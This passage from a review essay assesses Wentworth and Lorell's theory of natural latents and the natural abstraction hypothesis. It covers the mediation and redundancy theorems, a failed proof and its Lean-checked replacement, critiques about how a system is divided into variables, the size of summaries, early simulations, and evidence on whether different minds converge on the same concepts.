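where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does it all again. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, and leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about it. By the theorem, the bias must determine the first majority to within about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04.

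The theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy, so any two natural latents over the same variables carry the same information. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. The theorem also implies that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's must be computable from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

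Natural latents don't always exist. An exact natural latent exists between two variables only if some deterministic constraint makes them independent. Approximate natural latents can depend on how the variables are grouped. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a lot, so Wentworth and Lorell treat a thousand rolls as two batches of 500.

Grouping doesn't always make both errors small. If we divide the 10,000 measurements of the stick into two halves and take the length to the nearest centimetre as the latent, the two halves almost always give the same value. But they still share about 3.6 bits of information about the fraction of a centimetre. Finer rounding removes this shared information, but then the halves often give different last digits.

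### What became of the blankets

The definition of a natural latent uses no graph, blankets or distance. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, but their proofs don't require it. The choice of observed variables replaces the choice of blankets. For example, a gear's rotation can be a natural latent over two patches of the gear even though it is irrelevant in another galaxy.

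Blankets still fit into the theory. X₁ and X₂ are independent given a blanket between them, so the blanket satisfies mediation exactly. The central theorem then implies that the blanket also determines anything that each side determines on its own. If each of two patches determines the gear's rotation (suitably rounded) to within 0.01 bits, every blanket between them determines it to within 0.02 bits. This result is similar to the Telephone Theorem, but it applies at finite distance and holds for every choice of blanket.

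Resampling also kept a smaller role. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses it to construct a candidate latent from the distribution of the observed variables.

### A broken proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell require the observed variables to determine the latent. Their earlier work allowed "stochastic" natural latents, which replace redundancy with the weaker condition that X₁ adds nothing about Λ given X₂, and vice versa. A stochastic latent can include irrelevant noise, such as an unrelated coin flip. This weakens its guarantees, and Wentworth and Lorell said in the post announcing *Natural Latents* that a previous paper on stochastic latents had needed a confusing caveat throughout. But stochastic latents are easier to look for in data.

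*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) tries to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof, and nobody could repair it. The theorems about translation are unaffected because they assume a deterministic latent.

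In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that, for any two observed variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. He produced the proof with the help of language models and checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. Lorell and others soon reduced the factor to 96, and another contributor proved a version for more than two variables. With a factor of 96, a stochastic error of 0.01 bits still gives a bound of 0.96 bits, which is of little use for a latent that carries one bit. The best possible factor is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to be between about 2 and 5.

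### The choice of variables

All these definitions start from a system already divided into variables. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob agree on what X₁ and X₂ are.

Chan, Lang and Jenner show how much can depend on the way a system is divided into variables. In their example, two particles lie on a line, both near +10 or both near −10, with equal probability. Each particle's position also has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Either position is enough to tell which side the particles are on, and given the side, the positions are independent. The side is therefore a natural latent, containing one bit of information. But physicists can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and their separation. These two quantities are independent, and the side can't be inferred from the separation. Under this description, the system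 has no redundant information, and its only natural latent is a constant.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because causes act locally. It makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant patches of spacetime, and an animal's senses won't mix them by default. People can still describe each single patch in many ways, but this is harmless because relabelling a variable's values doesn't change its mutual information with anything else. A physicist who commented on the review said that researchers trying to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction face a similar problem, and that several also rely on locality to solve it.

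Jenner was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seemed reasonable to him, even though it mixes all of them. He also doubted that one could allow local changes of description while ruling out global ones. If people may redescribe any small neighbourhood, and neighbourhoods overlap, a long series of small changes can add up to one that mixes variables across the whole system.

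Locality also helps less when the variables are whole objects. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* opens with an example in which someone who has seen many pencils can guess that the next one is made of wood and graphite. But as a commenter pointed out, each variable in that example is already a pencil, so somebody must have picked out the pencils before the resampling began.

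## How far the results support the natural abstraction hypothesis

The Markov blanket results bear mostly on one part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that small summaries carry the information that matters far away, but they don't show that these summaries are small.

### The size of the summary

In February 2022, at the end of *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth wrote that the claim about small summaries was "now basically proven", assuming his proofs held up, but that he had not yet dealt with the summary's "dimension", meaning how many numbers it takes to write it down. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that dimension is what the claim is about. They agreed that our universe has small summaries at large distances, but they based this belief on everyday examples rather than the theorems, which also hold in systems where no information is lost.

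Wentworth replied that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". He said intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if there could only be a few of them, which he now thought was "arguably not true in general at all". A closed book is a counterexample. Its letters stay the same from one year to the next, so two snapshots of a long novel taken a year apart share about half a million constraints. That number is still tiny compared with the number of atoms in the book, but this follows from the properties of ink and paper, not from any theorem about blankets.

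Wentworth and Lorell's later theory does limit the size of a natural latent, if one exists. Each observed variable has to determine the latent, so the latent can't hold more information than the smallest of those variables, apart from the error:

H(Λ) ≤ H(Xᵢ) + H(Λ | Xᵢ)

If someone divides a gear into a million patches that each hold a thousand bits of detail, the patches together could hold up to a billion bits, but a natural latent over them holds at most about a thousand. This limit applies only if a natural latent exists, and the theory leaves open which physical systems have one.

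The answer also depends on how much error one accepts. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* examines the case where all the variables are jointly normal. The permitted error then sets a cutoff, and the latent drops any shared component below it. For example, two patches might share three independent components, with correlations that fall with distance *d* as 0.99ᵈ, 0.9ᵈ and 0.5ᵈ. If the cutoff is 0.1 bits per component, the weakest drops out at distance 2, the next at distance 10 and the last at distance 102. As the distance grows, a shared concept would therefore lose its parts one at a time instead of gradually blurring. The author presents this as an easy toy case, since real-world variables are not even approximately jointly normal.

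### The attempt with exponential families

Even if the summary is small, the distribution of the distant parts given that summary might be too complicated to write down. Wentworth hoped to rule this out by generalising the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a result in statistics about when a small summary can replace a large amount of data.

His version concerns *n* variables that interact only with a few neighbours once some parameters Θ are known. Suppose that a summary G(X), made up of far fewer than *n* numbers, keeps everything the variables reveal about Θ. Then most of the distribution must have a simple form, known as an exponential family, with a limited number of exceptions. If the variables are independent given Θ and there are no exceptions, the form is

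P(x | Θ) = h(x) · exp[U(Θ) · (g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ))] / Z(Θ)

Each variable contributes to the sum through its own function g, and the parameters affect the result only through U and the normalising factor Z. Flips of a coin with bias θ are an example. The probability of a particular sequence with *k* heads is

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = (1 − θ)ⁿ · exp[k · ln(θ/(1 − θ))]

Here g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the sum is *k*, the number of heads, which is all we need from the flips to estimate the bias. In a gas, g is the energy. Wentworth guessed that in general the functions g would be the deterministic constraints of the Telephone Theorem. If so, a program could store a few functions instead of an impossibly large table like the one for the chair.

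Soares, who had also questioned the use of infinite systems, objected that the theorem assumes the small summary G exists. He wanted to understand why the world so often allows such summaries, and thought assuming one was "akin to assuming the conclusion". Wentworth first answered that it was enough for Θ to be small, meaning that a small amount of information makes distant things independent.

The measurements of the stick show why that isn't enough. Θ is the stick's length, a single number, and the measurements are independent given the length. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of the measurements contains all their information about the length. But if the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers much more often, one generally has to keep the whole list of measurements to preserve that information. Θ is equally small in both cases, but a small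 G exists only in the first. Wentworth accepted the point, called it "a great big gap in the current theorems", and admitted that he had kept confusing the two.

He also needed to show that the theorem applied to abstractions at all. He planned to treat the starting state of the resampling process as Θ, the final state as X, and the conserved information as G. But this relied on the locality claim about resampling, whose proof turned out to be wrong. In 2022 he mentioned a proof that abstractions lead to exponential families. He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that this proof had also failed, and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

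### Simulations

Wentworth's first tests were simulations. In 2020 he built a system of 1,000 variables, each a weighted sum of earlier ones plus its own normally distributed noise:

Xᵢ = Zᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ Xⱼ (summing over all j < i)

He set about 95% of the weights θ to zero at random and drew the rest uniformly from between 0 and 0.3. He picked 100 of the variables and calculated the correlation between every pair. A single shared component accounted for about 98.9% of the correlation matrix by Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a run with 200 observed variables out of 2,000, the variables went abruptly from nearly independent to almost perfectly correlated as he raised the upper limit on the weights step by step.

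Wentworth suspected that noise in the hidden variables would destroy information that exists only in the relationship between variables, such as whether two coins match, and leave only information that is either purely local or present everywhere. His simulation, which he called a quick test, fits this idea, but it has little to do with distance. Any variable could depend directly on any earlier one, so most pairs were at most two steps apart, with no long series of blankets between them. No weight was negative either, so an early disturbance pushed nearly all the later variables in the same direction.

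Wentworth's *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) comes much closer to the blanket picture. This time he placed 50,000 variables at points in a plane and connected each to its near neighbours, so that most pairs were many steps apart. Every variable was again a weighted sum of its parents plus normal noise. He chose two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and asked how many weighted sums of the first neighbourhood's variables were needed to predict the second. In a system like this, the covariances between the two neighbourhoods determine this number.

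The strength of the components fell steeply, from about 600,000 to 122, then 0.2, then 0.001. Wentworth treated anything below roughly a hundred-millionth of the largest value as probable rounding error. On that basis the summary needed at most seven variables, and probably about three. When he replaced the second neighbourhood with a third, about three variables were again enough. Two of them were nearly the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996, so a summary made for one distant neighbourhood would largely work for another.

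He also checked whether he had just rediscovered the Markov blanket. The variables on the edge of a neighbourhood are a blanket, so they always form a valid summary. But when he enlarged a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its edge grew, while the number in the summary did not. Far less information reached distant places than a single blanket could have carried. This experiment bears more directly on nested blankets than any other experiment on the hypothesis.

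The test still used an artificial system. Wentworth tuned the weights to the border between two regimes. With smaller weights, noise wipes out everything over a distance, and with larger ones a single giant component dominates. He expected small summaries to be hardest to find on this border, so finding them there suggested that they would also exist on either side. He also tried random graphs in which even the most distant variables are only a few steps apart. These needed 10 or 12 summary variables, which matched between neighbourhoods only some of the time. This fits the idea that distance makes summaries small. None of these experiments tested whether the summaries are human concepts, since people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

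Wentworth hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating small regions of their possible states as linear. He thought that measuring how quickly nearby trajectories separate would be enough to work out the abstractions. According to his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, this plan "ran straight into a brick wall". A chaotic system keeps coming back close to its earlier states without ever repeating one exactly. A linear approximation around one state gives the rate of separation, but not where the trajectories go next or what information has been lost by the time they return. Wentworth then went back to theory and arrived at the Telephone Theorem.

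Later experiments had mixed results. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, but the attempt "basically did not work". Wentworth also tried a local version of the calculation on a neural network that generates images, and reported that it "worked quite well". He had not written up either experiment when Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed his work in 2023, so it's hard to give the reported success much weight.

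Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, no major test had appeared. Wentworth answered that he ran experiments to find the right theory, not to produce impressive evidence for other people. He also thought it was hardest to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing when it concerned the details he was still unsure about. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for the smallest latent that makes the pixels of a handwritten digit independent, and checking whether it records the digit and the style of writing. But they noted that the pixels don't form a sparse causal graph, because the writer's intention affects all of them and is not itself part of the image. The experiment could therefore test redundancy and latents, but not Markov blankets.

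### Human concepts

The case that people's concepts are summaries of this kind rests mainly on familiar examples such as gears and gases, which may be a biased sample. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) pointed out that nobody can explain simply why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. A simulation of the molecules gives the right answer, but a diagram of the causes would have arrows going everywhere, so textbooks don't print one. People notice the cases where a small summary works and leave the rest to computers. Another commenter thought that simple rules might do quite well at explaining why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −108°C. As in the Gaussian case, whether a small summary exists depends on how much precision one wants.

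Some human concepts, such as the number three, don't fit the mathematics very well either. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are lying on a floor, examining one of them doesn't show that there are three, whereas examining any patch of a gear shows how fast the gear is turning. One might recover the number three by comparing many sets of three things, but then somebody has to choose the sets. Chan, Lang and Jenner also note that the theory doesn't directly cover mathematical concepts, which matters because several concepts that alignment researchers want to define, such as modularity, seem closer to mathematics than to physical objects.

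### Whether different minds agree

The best argument that minds will converge is the gas example, which Soares explains well despite his doubts about the theorems. Suppose somebody wants to predict the velocity of particle 57 in a box of gas a long time from now. Learning more physics improves their predictions until they reach the standard formula based on the average energy. After that, being cleverer doesn't help until they can measure and simulate the entire gas almost perfectly. Anyone in the huge range between those two points, human or machine, has to use energy or something equivalent. Soares hoped that concepts like "tree" and "window" would work similarly, but he guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions. He thought a mind's design, training and goals would largely determine which ones it uses.

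Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translation applies beyond gases, but the function it guarantees between two agents' latents may be useless in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a method of scrambling data that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. No two inputs give the same output, so the output f(X) shares all of its information with X:

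I(X; f(X)) = H(X)

Suppose one AI system stores a person's location as X and another stores it as f(X). Information theory treats the two records as equivalent, but nobody can find the person by reading the second. An AI system probably wouldn't scramble its own concepts like this, because it has to use them too. Still, a concept could be spread over millions of connections in a form that the network can use but people can't decode. Shared information is then not enough for alignment, because people also need to recognise the concepts inside a system. Wentworth fully agreed with this objection and said that representation had been his main topic for the past month.

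Other critics argue that what counts as relevant depends on who is asking. When Wentworth announced his project in 2021, a commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining how a third island, which may not exist, moves relative to the stars. Anthropologists who were used to charts had trouble understanding this, and some thought the island was an emergency refuge. The navigators had great difficulty with charts. Both groups sail the same ocean with the same kind of brain, yet they use different concepts because they have different tools and tasks.

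Wentworth replied that a mind's values affect which abstractions it picks, but not which ones are available. An alien who doesn't care about anything on Earth's surface will have no concept of a tree, just like an alien who has never seen Earth. But he expected the available concepts to be roughly discrete, with none only slightly different from the concept of a tree. If so, one could define human concepts precisely without first modeling human values in detail.

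The blanket results don't establish this discreteness. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the mathematics identifies all the surviving information without dividing it into separate concepts. For a gear, this information includes the speed ω and the temperature T, but also every mixture ωᵃ · Tᵇ. Varying *a* and *b* smoothly gives a continuous range of candidate concepts. *The Plan − 2025 Update* offers a partial answer, which is to look for components that are natural over different chunks of a system. This can help divide an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors. It's less clear how it would separate speed from temperature in a single gear, where the same patches of metal reveal both.

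Studies of neural networks provide more direct evidence about convergence, but Chan, Lang and Jenner found in 2023 that this evidence was mixed. Image classifiers with different designs often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and researchers can often line up the internal representations of different networks. Some of the networks' concepts also match human ones, such as trees in image generators and chess concepts in the game-playing system AlphaZero. But networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups ended up with different representations, even when they had the same design and saw the same training data in the same order. None of these studies measured what information crosses a blanket, so they bear on the wider hypothesis but not on the blanket account of it.

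A critic of the hypothesis argued in 2026 that current AI systems agree because they all learn from photographs, text and code that people made, and because they have similar built-in biases. On this view, systems that learned from data at other physical scales might settle on other concepts. Agreement on shared data is still some evidence for the hypothesis, because Wentworth expects convergence only among minds that develop in the same environment. But it doesn't show whether the systems have learned the structure of the world or the way people have recorded it. Finding out would require systems trained on data that people had done little to select or describe.

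Some of the concepts that matter most for alignment may be among the least natural. Another commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* suggested that love, humour and perhaps consciousness depend on the design of the human mind, so an AI system with a different design might not form the same concepts, even if it shared human concepts of gears and trees.

### The programme at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, Wentworth's main focus had moved on from natural latents. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes them as arguably the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem, and the search for the next one as "wide open". One line of work is to start with physical systems and work out which abstractions suit them. The other is to start with minds, by training neural networks of several designs on images or video of the real world and looking for similarities in what the networks represent and how.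 This second line would test convergence much more directly than the theorems do, but Wentworth considers it less developed than the first.

Wentworth now describes the Telephone Theorem as showing that information which travels any significant distance must be approximately conserved. This goes beyond what he proved, since a bit such as B can travel a few layers while losing most of its information.

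Several problems remain even where natural latents exist. The theory may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, but it doesn't supply the law that connects them. It also gives little guidance on how to represent a summary, which was the encoding objection of 2023. Another problem arises when someone who knows the high-level summary wants to fill in realistic details for one small neighbourhood. The summary accounts for the influence of distant parts, but the neighbourhood still depends on the variables immediately around it, which form its Markov blanket. One would first have to draw realistic values for those variables, and Wentworth doesn't yet know how to do this.
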